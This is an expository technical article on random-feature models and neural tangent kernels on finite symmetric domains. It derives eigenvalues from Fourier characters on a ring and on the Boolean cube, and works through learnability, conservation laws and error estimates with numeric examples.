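# Random-feature and neural tangent kernel theories of generalisation on structured finite domains

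## Fixed features, kernels and Fourier bases on a finite set of inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. Generalisation is how well the trained function does on other inputs. It is hard to calculate for most networks because their inner layers compute features that change during training.

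Random-feature models and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) are simplified models of a network that avoid this difficulty by fixing the features before training and fitting only a linear predictor on top of them. Training then reduces to least squares, which has an exact solution. The theory is most concrete when the possible inputs form a finite set with some symmetry, such as strings of bits, points spaced evenly around a ring, or the elements of a group (a set with a rule for combining any two of its members). Fourier analysis splits every function on such a set into simple waves, and the model's behaviour can be worked out from how it handles each wave.

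### Functions as tables

A function on a finite domain of M inputs can be written as a table with M rows, one for each input. For example, the majority function on three bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1, has a table with eight rows. Its value is +1 when at least two of the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. The table for a function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 rows, too many to label by hand.

A learner of such a function sees n of the M rows, the training set, and fills in the rest. Test error is the mean squared difference between the learner's table and the true one, but papers differ in which rows they average over. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) averages over the whole input distribution, including training inputs. Others count only the unseen rows. If the learner reproduces n distinct training rows exactly, the whole-table error is (1 − n/M) times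 the error on the unseen rows. The choice therefore matters little when n is a small fraction of M, but the two errors differ by a factor of two when the training set covers half the table.

The n training rows do not determine the other M − n rows, because any values there would be consistent with the examples. The values a learner fills in depend on its built-in preference for some tables over others. For a fixed-feature model, a matrix describes this preference exactly.

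### From features to a kernel

Let φ be a feature map, which turns an input x into a list of N numbers. The model's prediction is the inner product ⟨b, φ(x)⟩ for some list of weights b. Ridge regression chooses the b that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨b, φ(xᵢ)⟩)² + λ‖b‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ sets the size of the penalty on large weights. The best b is always a combination of the training inputs' own feature vectors, because a component at right angles to all of them would leave every training prediction unchanged and only add to the penalty. So b = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(xᵢ), and once that goes back into the formula, the features appear only through the inner products K(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩. The prediction becomes

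f̂(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with a = (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ y,

where Kₙ is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs and I is the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, point out, the feature list may even be infinitely long, since only the inner products enter the calculation.

On a finite domain of M inputs, the kernel is an M-by-M matrix with one entry for each pair of inputs. Two feature maps that give the same matrix give the same predictions from every training set.

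### Random features and the limit of many neurons

Random features began as a way to save computing time. Kernel methods need the n-by-n matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and Rahimi and Recht observed in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* that training a kernel machine on half a million examples could take days. They proposed replacing the kernel's features with a short list of random features whose inner products approximate the kernel.

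Their main construction works for kernels that depend only on the difference x − x'. By Bochner's theorem, such a kernel, scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution over frequencies. They draw a frequency ω from that distribution and use cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) as two features. The inner product of these features for inputs x and x' is cos(ω·(x − x')), and its average over ω is exactly K(x, x'). If they estimate K(x, x') by averaging over D independent frequencies, the probability of an error of ε or more for a given pair of inputs is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2).

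On a finite domain, adding up the bound over all pairs of inputs bounds the error for all of them at once, whereas Rahimi and Recht needed a further argument on a continuous domain. For 256 inputs, about 3,100 random frequencies bring every entry of the kernel matrix within 0.1 of its true value with probability 99%.

On a dataset of 522,000 forest plots, an exact support vector machine (a standard kernel classifier) took 44 hours and reached 2.2% error. Ridge regression reached the same error in 25 minutes using random features that record which cell of a randomly placed grid an input falls into. The cosine features did much worse, with 11.6% error, so the choice of random feature can greatly affect accuracy.

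A neural network with random weights offers another supply of random features. Take a two-layer network, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), where each of N neurons multiplies the input by its own weights wᵢ and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. Draw the wᵢ at random, leave them alone, and fit only the output weights aᵢ. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, describe this frozen network as a random-feature model like any other. With a factor of 1/√N on each feature its kernel is

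K_N(x, x') = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) σ(⟨wᵢ, x'⟩).

This is an average of N independent random terms, so by the law of large numbers each entry converges, as N grows, to its expected value K(x, x') = E[σ(⟨w, x⟩) σ(⟨w, x'⟩)] over the random weights w. A finite domain has finitely many entries, so the whole matrix converges, and with any positive ridge penalty the predictions do too. In this limit, ridge regression on random neurons becomes kernel ridge regression with kernel K. The law of large numbers doesn't tell us how many neurons a good approximation needs, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari treat as a separate and harder question.

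Neal (1994) had already reached the same kernel by a different route. He studied the functions computed by networks whose weights are all random, including the output weights, as the hidden layer grows. The network's output at one input is a sum of N independent contributions. If the output weights shrink in proportion to 1/√N, the central limit theorem makes that sum Gaussian as N grows. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) restates the argument for any number of inputs jointly.

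On a finite domain of M inputs, the whole table of outputs of an untrained, infinitely wide network is one random draw from an M-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The covariance matrix of this distribution is the averaged kernel, up to constants set by the variances of the weights. Prediction then needs only this matrix and can be done without the network itself. Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* derives formulas for the covariance with two common types of hidden unit, and notes the odd consequence that an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

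We call this kernel the conjugate kernel. For a deeper network, we define it the same way, using the last hidden layer's features.

### The linearisation behind the neural tangent kernel

Freezing every layer but the last leaves out most of what happens in training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a kernel that takes in all the weights. Write θ for the full list of weights and θ₀ for their random starting values. If training moves θ only a little, a first-order expansion gives

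f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights, the list of rates at which the output at x responds to each weight. The right-hand side may be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the change θ − θ₀. It is therefore a fixed-feature model whose feature map is x ↦ ∇f(x; θ₀), with one feature per weight. Its kernel is the NTK:

Θ(x, x') = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x'; θ₀)⟩.

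The linear model has to fit the labels minus the initial output f(x; θ₀). Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that one can choose starting weights that make this output zero and are still close to the usual random ones, and theorists usually do so or ignore the term.

The same kernel comes out of the training dynamics without any approximation. Suppose gradient descent takes very small steps on half the sum of squared training errors. The weights then move at the rate

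dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ),

and by the chain rule the output at any input x, in the training set or outside it, moves at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

So an error at one training input changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ). This equation holds for a network of any width if Θ is computed from the current weights at each moment, and becomes an approximation when Θ is held constant. Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks (each neuron reads every neuron in the layer below), the NTK at random starting weights tends to a non-random kernel as the hidden layers grow wider, and that in this limit it stays constant over any fixed stretch of training. Whether a network of practical width stays near its starting kernel depends on its width, the scale of its output and the length of training.

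The gradient of the two-layer network has two parts. The derivative with respect to an output weight aᵢ is the random feature σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩). The gradient with respect to the hidden weights wᵢ is aᵢ σ'(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) x, where σ' is the derivative of σ, and this adds d features per neuron for inputs with d coordinates. Inner products add across the two parts, so the NTK equals the conjugate kernel plus a term for the hidden weights. Jacot and colleagues found the same split at every depth, with one term for the last layer's learning and one for all the layers below. The conjugate kernel therefore corresponds to training only the last layer on top of random features, and the NTK corresponds to training every layer in the linear approximation.

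Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give both terms in closed form for the activation function max(0, z), known as ReLU, in a two-layer network without biases (constants added to a neuron's input). For inputs of length one, let u be their inner product. The conjugate kernel is

κ₁(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π,

and the hidden-weight term is u(1 − arccos(u)/π). Strings of four bits, scaled to length one, make a convenient case, because each bit in which two strings differ lowers u by exactly one half. The formulas then give these values:

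| Bits that differ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Conjugate kernel | 1 | 0.609 | 0.318 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Hidden-weight term | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.167 | 0 |
| NTK | 2 | 0.942 | 0.318 | −0.058 | 0 |

Each kernel is a 16-by-16 matrix containing only these five numbers, repeated in a regular pattern that makes the matrix easy to analyse.

### Eigenfunctions on a finite set

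A kernel acts on functions by weighted averaging. With all M inputs equally likely, it turns a function g into

(Kg)(x) = (1/M) Σ_y K(x, y) g(y).

An eigenfunction is a nonzero function that this operation only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Written as tables of values, the eigenfunctions are the eigenvectors of the M-by-M matrix K/M. If some inputs are more likely than others, their probabilities replace 1/M, as Yang and Salman (2019) explain in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. The eigenfunctions will generally change too.

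Because the matrix is symmetric and comes from inner products, it has M mutually orthogonal eigenfunctions φ₁, …, φ_M, and their eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_M are never negative. Scale each eigenfunction so that its mean square is one. Every table is then a unique combination of them, and the kernel itself is

K(x, x') = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x').

This formula gives a new feature map for the same kernel, with features √λᵢ φᵢ(x). To produce c times the eigenfunction φᵢ, the model needs a weight of c/√λᵢ on that feature, which adds c²/λᵢ to the ridge penalty. For the same c, the penalty is therefore larger for eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. If the eigenvalue is zero, the model cannot produce the eigenfunction.

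For an arbitrary kernel, one has to find the eigenvectors numerically, and they may have no recognisable structure. Symmetry makes it possible to write them down in advance.

### Characters of a ring and of the Boolean cube

The positions 0, 1, …, M − 1 on a ring form a group under addition modulo M. Strings of d bits, written as plus and minus ones, form a group under multiplication position by position. Both groups are commutative, meaning the order of combination doesn't matter. A character of such a group is a nonzero complex-valued function χ that turns the group's operation into multiplication, so on the ring χ(a + b) = χ(a)χ(b). A finite commutative group with M elements has exactly M characters, and they are mutually orthogonal.

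On the ring, the characters are the waves χ_k(j) = exp(2πi·jk/M), for k = 0, 1, …, M − 1, where χ_k completes k full cycles around the ring. For a real basis, one can replace the waves at frequencies k and M − k with √2 cos(2πjk/M) and √2 sin(2πjk/M). Simon and colleagues illustrate their theory on a ring of ten points, where the real basis consists of the constant function, four cosine and sine pairs, and a wave that alternates between +1 and −1.

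On the Boolean cube, each subset S of the d positions gives one character, the product of the bits in S:

χ_S(x) = Π_{i∈S} xᵢ.

There are 2^d of these, as many as there are strings. Multiplying χ_S by χ_T cancels the bits that they share and leaves the product of the bits in exactly one of the two sets. Unless S and T are the same, that product averages to zero over the cube, which proves orthogonality. The degree of a character is the number of bits in S, and every function on the cube is a unique combination of characters. For the majority of three bits the combination is

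maj(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

which has three terms of degree one and one of degree three.

### Why symmetry makes the characters eigenfunctions

Suppose that a kernel on the ring depends only on the difference between its two inputs, so that K(x, y) = k(x − y) for some function k. Apply it to a character χ and substitute z = x − y in the sum:

(Kχ)(x) = (1/M) Σ_y k(x − y) χ(y) = (1/M) Σ_z k(z) χ(x − z) = χ(x) · (1/M) Σ_z k(z) χ(−z).

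The last step uses only the defining property of a character, χ(x − z) = χ(x)χ(−z). The factor that multiplies χ(x) does not involve x, so χ is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is a Fourier coefficient of k. The argument holds whatever the shape of k, and on any finite commutative group. Groups in which order matters, such as the permutations of five objects, need matrices in place of the numbers χ(x). Since k(z) = k(−z), a wave on the ring and its mirror image share an eigenvalue, so the real cosine and sine are also eigenfunctions.

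On the Boolean cube every string is its own inverse, so the difference between x and y is the product string xy, which has −1 exactly where the two disagree. The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the entries of xy, so a kernel that depends only on the inner product depends only on the difference and meets the condition. The same holds on the ring if position j is the point at angle 2πj/M on the unit circle, because the inner product of positions j and j' is then cos(2π(j − j')/M).

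Wide networks satisfy this condition because their initial weights are Gaussian and have no preferred direction. The averaged kernel of a fully connected network therefore depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. All points on the cube have the same length, as do all points on the circle, so on these domains the kernel depends only on the inner product. Yang and Salman used this to prove that the characters are eigenfunctions of both the conjugate kernel and the NTK on the cube, at any depth, and that the eigenvalue depends only on the degree of the character, since reordering the bits of both inputs in the same way leaves their inner product unchanged.

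The argument requires all inputs to be equally likely, because unequal probabilities would invalidate the substitution of z for y. It also requires the kernel to be the average over random weights. The kernel K_N of a particular network with finitely many neurons lacks the averaged kernel's symmetry because its random weights point in particular directions, so its eigenfunctions are only approximately the characters.

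The four-bit kernels above show how little work is left once the eigenfunctions are known. For a single bit, say x₁, the eigenvalue is the average of k(z)z₁ over the 16 strings z. Grouping the strings by their number of minus signs gives, for the conjugate kernel,

(1 + 2 × 0.609 + 0 × 0.318 − 2 × 0.109 − 1 × 0)/16 = 0.125.

The same sum for the other degrees, and for the NTK, gives the whole set of eigenvalues:

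| Degree | Number of characters | Conjugate kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.361 | 0.466 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

### Too few neurons and too few examples

A fixed-feature model can get a table wrong for two reasons. One is that its features may be unable to represent the table, even if the learner sees every row. A network with N random neurons can produce only linear combinations of N fixed tables, one per neuron. For functions of 20 bits, the tables that a network of 1,000 neurons can produce form a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, while the space of all tables has 1,048,576. The approximation error is the mean squared distance from the true table to the nearest one the network can produce, and more examples do not reduce it.

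With infinitely many neurons, the model is the averaged kernel itself. If all the kernel's eigenvalues are positive, the model can represent every table on the domain, so the approximation error is zero. The remaining error comes from seeing only n rows. This is the estimation error, which Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, call statistical error, and adding neurons does not reduce it. Real random-feature models have both errors. The data that such a model fits form an n-by-N matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the smaller of n and N.

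Liu and colleagues treat how far K_N is from K as a separate question from how many neurons are needed for predictions to lose no accuracy. A close match between the two matrices does not by itself guarantee good predictions.

Some approximation error remains however many neurons the network has, and the zeros in the table above are an example. ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so for a two-layer ReLU network f without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is always linear in x, and f cannot contain a product of three bits. Majority of three bits has a coefficient of −½ on such a product, so the lowest mean squared error this kind of network can reach is ¼, even with every input in the training set and unlimited neurons. Training the hidden weights would not help, since the identity holds for any weights. Bietti and Mairal find that the same odd degrees are missing for inputs on a sphere, and note that adding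 a bias to the neurons may restore them.

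## Points on a ring: how eigenvalues divide a fixed budget of learning

On a ring of M points, any kernel that depends only on the difference between two positions has sine and cosine waves as its eigenfunctions, so its M eigenvalues describe it completely. My example has M = 10, with eigenvalue 9 for the constant function, 7/3, 1, 1/4 and 1/9 for frequencies 1 to 4, and 1/9 for frequency 5. Frequencies 1 to 4 each have a cosine and a sine, giving ten waves in all. I chose these eigenvalues for easy arithmetic, but the downward trend is typical. For the NTK of a ReLU network with four hidden layers on a ring of 256 points, Simon and colleagues found that eigenvalues fall with frequency, apart from a few exceptions near the top.

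The learner is kernel ridge regression on n labelled positions, and f̂ is its prediction. From here on δ stands for the ridge penalty, so that λ can stand for eigenvalues. When δ = 0, f̂ reproduces the training labels exactly.

### Five evenly spaced examples

Suppose the learner sees the labels at the five even positions. The cosines of frequency 1 and frequency 4 take identical values there, so any split of the weight between them fits the labels equally well, and the kernel determines the split. Regression with zero ridge returns the function with the smallest penalty among those that fit. Here, it puts weights c₁ and c₄ on the two cosines, with c₁ + c₄ = 1, to minimise c₁²/λ₁ + c₄²/λ₄. The resulting weights are proportional to the eigenvalues, with 21/22 on frequency 1 and 1/22 on frequency 4.

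If the target is the cosine of frequency 1, the mean squared error is 2 × (1/22)² = 0.004. If the target is the cosine of frequency 4, the learner returns the same function, but the error is 2 × (21/22)² = 1.82. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

The sines of frequencies 1 and 4 pair up in the same way. So do the cosines of frequencies 2 and 3, and the sines of those frequencies. The constant pairs with frequency 5, which makes five pairs for five examples. Regression recovers some fraction of each function when that function is the target, and the two fractions in a pair add up to one.

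Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, gives the rule of thumb that after n examples, the error is roughly the part of the target that lies beyond the kernel's first n eigenfunctions. This is provable for kernels that depend only on distance when the data lie on a regular lattice.

### The total never changes

Simon and colleagues call the fractions in this example learnabilities. For a target f scaled to have mean square one, the learnability on a given training set is the average of f(x)f̂(x) over the domain, where f̂ is the function that regression returns. It is one if f̂ equals f and zero if f̂ is orthogonal to f. The learnability of f itself is the average of this quantity over random training sets. By their conservation law, when the ridge is zero, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n on every training set.

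On a finite domain the proof is short. Predictions depend linearly on the labels, so f̂ = Af, where A is an M-by-M matrix that depends on the training inputs but not on f. The learnability of f is then (1/M) fᵀAf. Summing this over an orthogonal basis gives the trace of A, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the same for every basis. The diagonal entry at input x measures how much the label at x affects the prediction at x. For a training input it is 1, because the fit reproduces that label. For any other input it is 0, because the label there isn't used in training. With n training inputs, the trace is therefore n.

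The total is n for any learner that is linear in the labels and fits them exactly, so no choice of kernel can raise it. Simon and colleagues' proof shows that a ridge penalty δ > 0 lowers the total to Σⱼ dⱼ/(dⱼ + δ), where d₁, …, dₙ are the eigenvalues of Kₙ.

They also prove that an extra example never lowers the learnability of an eigenfunction, and that raising one eigenvalue can only help its own eigenfunction and can only hurt the others. The expected error on a normalised target is at least (1 − learnability)², so a function with low learnability has a large error. Their lower bound for learning parities comes from this inequality. A kernel therefore does well on some targets only at the expense of others, and its performance on a given target depends on whether its large eigenvalues belong to functions that the target contains.

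### Random examples

When the n positions are random, waves no longer fall into neat pairs, and how they mix depends on the positions drawn. The standard approximation to the average over training sets uses a single number κ, the effective regularisation, defined by

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

The right-hand side falls as κ grows, so there is one positive solution. The learnability of eigenfunction i is then

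Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

A wave whose eigenvalue equals κ has learnability one half. Learnability rises towards one as the eigenvalue grows and falls towards zero as it shrinks. When δ = 0, the equation for κ is the conservation law, and a positive ridge uses up δ/κ of the n units.

For a target f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ, with noise of variance ε² on the training and test labels, the estimated test error is

E(f) = E₀ (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²), where E₀ = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

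E₀, the overfitting coefficient, is the error the model would have if the labels were pure noise of variance one. It becomes very large when the first n eigenfunctions account for nearly all the learnability, which happens when the eigenvalues drop sharply after the nth.

In the ten-point example with n = 4 and no ridge, κ = 1 solves the equation. The squared learnabilities add up to 2.4, so E₀ = 4/(4 − 2.4) = 2.5.

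| Frequency | Number of waves | Eigenvalue | Learnability | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 2 | 7/3 | 0.7 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 2.025 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 2.025 |

The learnabilities of the ten waves add up to 4. From four random examples, the learner gets the slow waves roughly right, but for frequency 3 and above it does worse than predicting zero. These errors are averages over all ten points, and on the six unseen points alone they are 10/6 times as large.

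For frequency 4, the error of 2.025 is the sum of a bias of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a variance of 1.215. The bias arises because the average prediction contains only a tenth of the wave, and the variance because the prediction changes from one training set to another. Simon and colleagues' formula for the variance of each coefficient, Lᵢ²E(f)/n, puts about three quarters of the total variance in the constant and the two waves of frequency 1. The learner has fitted a few values of a fast wave with a slow one, much as it did with evenly spaced points.

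A fifth example would add one unit of learnability, and Simon and colleagues show that with zero ridge each wave receives a share proportional to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). At n = 4 the share is about 0.16 for each wave of frequency 2, which is half learned, and about 0.06 for the constant, which is already mostly learned. The wave of frequency 4 also receives about 0.06. Researchers use the term spectral bias for this tendency to learn functions in order of their eigenvalues, which on the ring means learning slow waves first.

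Even the very first example can do harm, and here the ring allows an exact calculation. With one training point x₁, the prediction is f(x₁)K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). Averaging over x₁ gives an error for eigenfunction i of exactly

1 − 2λᵢ/S + Σⱼ λⱼ²/S²,

where S is the sum of the eigenvalues, 16.5 in the example. For frequency 1 this is 1.06, slightly worse than having no data. Only the constant function improves, to 0.25. Simon and colleagues derive the same rise from the general formula, whose slope at n = 0 equals this first step, and they confirm it in experiments. It accounts for earlier plots in which kernel regression got worse as soon as it saw any data.

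### Where the Gaussian approximation enters

The conservation law is exact, and so is part of the derivation of the formula from it. For any training set, the learnability of eigenfunction i has the form λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), where κᵢ depends on the training inputs and on the other eigenvalues but not on λᵢ. On the ring, shifting all the training points by the same amount leaves averages over training sets unchanged, so when the target is a single character, the average prediction is a multiple of that character.

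The approximation uses a single κ for every eigenfunction and every training set. Simon and colleagues justify it by replacing the values φᵢ(xⱼ) with independent Gaussian random numbers. They then argue that κᵢ hardly varies between training sets when n is large, and that all the κᵢ are nearly equal because adding or removing one eigenfunction among many hardly changes them. The conservation law fixes the common value. They differentiate the average prediction with respect to the eigenvalues to get the variances, and from those the test error. They describe these results as nonrigorous.

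For points on a ring, the Gaussian replacement is false because one position determines the values of all the waves, and the squares of the cosine and sine of the same frequency always add up to 2. In the ten-point problem, the formula's estimate is poor at first but improves quickly. With one example, the constant function has an exact learnability of 9/16.5 = 0.55, while the formula gives 0.44. With two examples, the exact value, averaged over all 45 pairs of positions, is 0.74, while the formula gives 0.69.

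In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) state that for the formula to become exact, the eigenfunctions must behave as independent Gaussian or similarly well-behaved variables, and n must grow in proportion to the number of eigenfunctions in each range of eigenvalues. They add that no realistic problem meets these conditions, but that the formula's errors are small even at modest n. Simon and colleagues note a further correction of order δ/M on finite domains when the learner samples without repeats and uses a positive ridge.

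Simon and colleagues trace the risk formula to Sollich, who derived it in 2001 for Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan rederived it in 2020 with the replica method from statistical physics and connected it to the NTK. Jacot and co-authors derived it the same year using random matrix theory, and also found a way to estimate the test error from the training data alone. Statisticians studying linear regression and researchers studying kernels derived equivalent formulas while largely unaware of each other's work.

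### Tests on wide and narrow networks

Simon and colleagues tested the conservation law on a ring of ten points, using each of the ten waves in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to exactly n for NTK regression and approximately n for wide trained networks, across several activation functions and depths.

They then tested the estimates of learnability and error on a ring of 256 points, the 8-bit Boolean cube, a sphere, and pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had four hidden layers of 500 neurons each. On the artificial domains they averaged over 30 random draws, and they subtracted each network's initial output so that training started from the zero function. The estimates closely matched the results for both NTK regression and the trained networks. When they divided every eigenvalue by κ, the learnabilities from the ring, cube and sphere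 all fell on the same S-shaped curve. Higher learning rates made the match worse, as one would expect if large steps move a network away from its initial kernel.

The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so they repeated the cube experiment at widths down to 20. The predictions remained informative down to about 50 neurons per layer. At every width, the networks learned low-degree products of bits better than high-degree ones. They ran this test only on the cube, so it does not show how narrow a network on the ring could be while the predictions remain informative.

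Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer in the limit where the training points fill the whole circle. In the infinitely wide network, the remaining error in a wave with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so low-frequency waves, which have larger eigenvalues, disappear from the error first. For a fixed set of low frequencies, he proved that using n random training points changes this result by an amount of order 1/√n, and that a finite width m changes the initial kernel by an amount of order 1/√m. Letting the kernel evolve caused a larger departure. Narrow networks then reached a lower loss by strengthening their lowest frequencies, while their kernels got no closer to the Fourier basis. A kernel fixed at the start cannot reproduce this form of bias towards low frequencies.

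Stopping gradient descent after time t acts much like adding a ridge penalty of δ = n/t. The equation for κ then gives a minimum of δ/n = 1/t, so when training is short, extra examples stop helping once κ is near 1/t. Simon and colleagues use this to explain why networks stopped after the same number of steps often do equally well with training sets of very different sizes, until the smaller sets have been fitted completely.

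### Recent extensions, and data of low dimension

On the ring, a Fourier transform gives the eigenvalues. For photographs, researchers had to build a large kernel matrix and diagonalise it to get the eigenvalues for the risk formula. Karkada and colleagues replaced this step with an approximation that needs only the covariance of the data and a polynomial expansion of the target. Its eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian data. The team put the resulting eigenvalues into the risk formula to predict the error of kernel regression on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, and the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

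Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, applied the formula to a problem in which each input contains seven worked examples of an unknown linear rule, and the learner has to apply that rule to a new point. The training data came from only 16 rules. Theory and kernel experiments agreed closely up to 50,000 training inputs, the most that Turnbull and Simon could run. The kernel again learns in the order set by the eigenvalues, starting with the average of the 16 rules, then a cubic approximation that also works on new rules, and then higher-degree terms that pull its answers towards the 16 it has seen. In the theory, error on new rules therefore falls and later rises as the training set grows.

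Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR*, doubt that the Gaussian assumption holds in practice. They derive an error bound without it, based on how accurately a finite sample estimates the kernel matrix's eigenvectors. They also dispute that training error is a useful guide to test error, since a kernel matrix of full rank can fit any labels almost perfectly. The ring example supports this at zero ridge, where training error is zero for all ten waves but the estimated test error runs from 0.025 to 2.025. In their experiments, a ridge penalty helped only when the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The risk formula is consistent with this, because a ridge lowers the overfitting coefficient, which matters most for fast waves, but increases the bias on slow ones.

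Researchers still only partly understand why the formula works so well for non-Gaussian features. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) offers one explanation, specific to least squares, by showing that the test error can match the Gaussian prediction even when the distribution of the model's outputs does not.

The known failures are mostly in low dimensions. Simon and colleagues cite Tomasini and co-authors, who showed in 2022 that the Gaussian assumption does not quite hold in certain noisy low-dimensional problems, and Sollich and Halees, who discussed contrived counterexamples twenty years earlier. Karkada and colleagues found that their predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for the ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel (which decays exponentially with distance) got worse as the effective dimension of the data fell, because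 the lengths of the inputs then vary too much. This error is in the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions used in the risk formula, not in the formula itself. It cannot occur on the ring, where all points have the same length and the eigenfunctions are known exactly.

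## Strings of bits: which functions an untrained network favours

Degree on the Boolean cube corresponds to frequency on the ring. A function's coefficients measure how much of each degree it contains. The coefficient of f on the character χ_S is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all 2^d strings. Majority of three bits agrees with x₁ on six of the eight strings and disagrees on two, so its coefficient on x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½, and by symmetry the same is true for x₂ and x₃. It agrees with the product x₁x₂x₃ only on the two strings whose bits are all equal, so its coefficient on the product is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The squared coefficients add up to the function's mean square, here 4 × ¼ = 1, with three quarters from degree one and a quarter from degree three.

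The coefficients also give a function's sensitivity, the average number of bits in a random string that would change the output if flipped individually. For a function with values ±1, sensitivity is the average degree of its characters, weighted by the squared coefficients. For majority of three it is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5.

Unlike majority, most functions have most of their Fourier weight near degree d/2. If a coin toss fills each row of the table, every character has the same expected squared coefficient, 1/2^d, and most characters have degree near d/2. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, proved that almost every Boolean function shares all its coefficients up to a degree slightly below d/2 with some other Boolean function. Coefficients up to a degree slightly above d/2 determine almost every function. The gap between these two degrees is of order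 √(d log d). Functions of low degree are therefore a tiny minority, so preferring them amounts to a strong assumption about the target.

### Eigenvalues by degree

By the theorem of Yang and Salman, the conjugate kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network have one eigenvalue for each degree. To calculate it, write K(x, y) = Φ(t), with t = ⟨x, y⟩/d. The eigenvalue at degree k is

μ_k = E[x₁x₂⋯x_k Φ((x₁ + … + x_d)/d)],

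where the average runs over all strings. Grouping the strings by their number r of minus signs, as in the four-bit example, leaves d + 1 terms:

μ_k = 2^(−d) Σ_r C_r Φ(1 − 2r/d),

where C_r is the coefficient of z^r in (1 − z)^k (1 + z)^(d−k). On a sphere, each eigenvalue requires an integral against a rapidly oscillating polynomial, which is why Yang and Salman preferred to compute on the cube.

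The formula also shows how eigenvalues shrink with degree. Averaging over a bit that appears in the product gives half the difference between Φ with that bit at +1 and Φ with it at −1. Flipping one bit moves t by 2/d, so half the difference is about Φ′(t)/d, and k bits give about Φ^(k)(t)/d^k, where Φ^(k) is the kth derivative. When d is large, t is close to zero for most settings of the remaining bits, so for fixed k, d^k μ_k tends to Φ^(k)(0).

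There are about d^k/k! characters of degree k, so their eigenvalues sum to about Φ^(k)(0)/k!, the coefficient of t^k in the Taylor series of Φ. A character of degree three has a far smaller eigenvalue than a single bit, but on 128 bits there are 341,376 such characters, and together they may account for a sizeable part of the kernel.

### A kernel that stops at degree two

The kernel (1 + t)² on four bits is small enough to expand by hand. A two-layer network with the activation function σ(z) = 1 + √2 z + (z² − 1)/√2 has this as its conjugate kernel. With y fixed as the string of all plus ones, t = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. Squaring it gives four terms xᵢ² = 1 and twice each of the six products of two different bits, so

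(1 + t)² = 1 + 2t + t² = 5/4 + ½ Σᵢ xᵢ + ⅛ Σ_{i<j} xᵢxⱼ.

The eigenvalues are the coefficients:

| Degree | Number of characters | Eigenvalue | Total for the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
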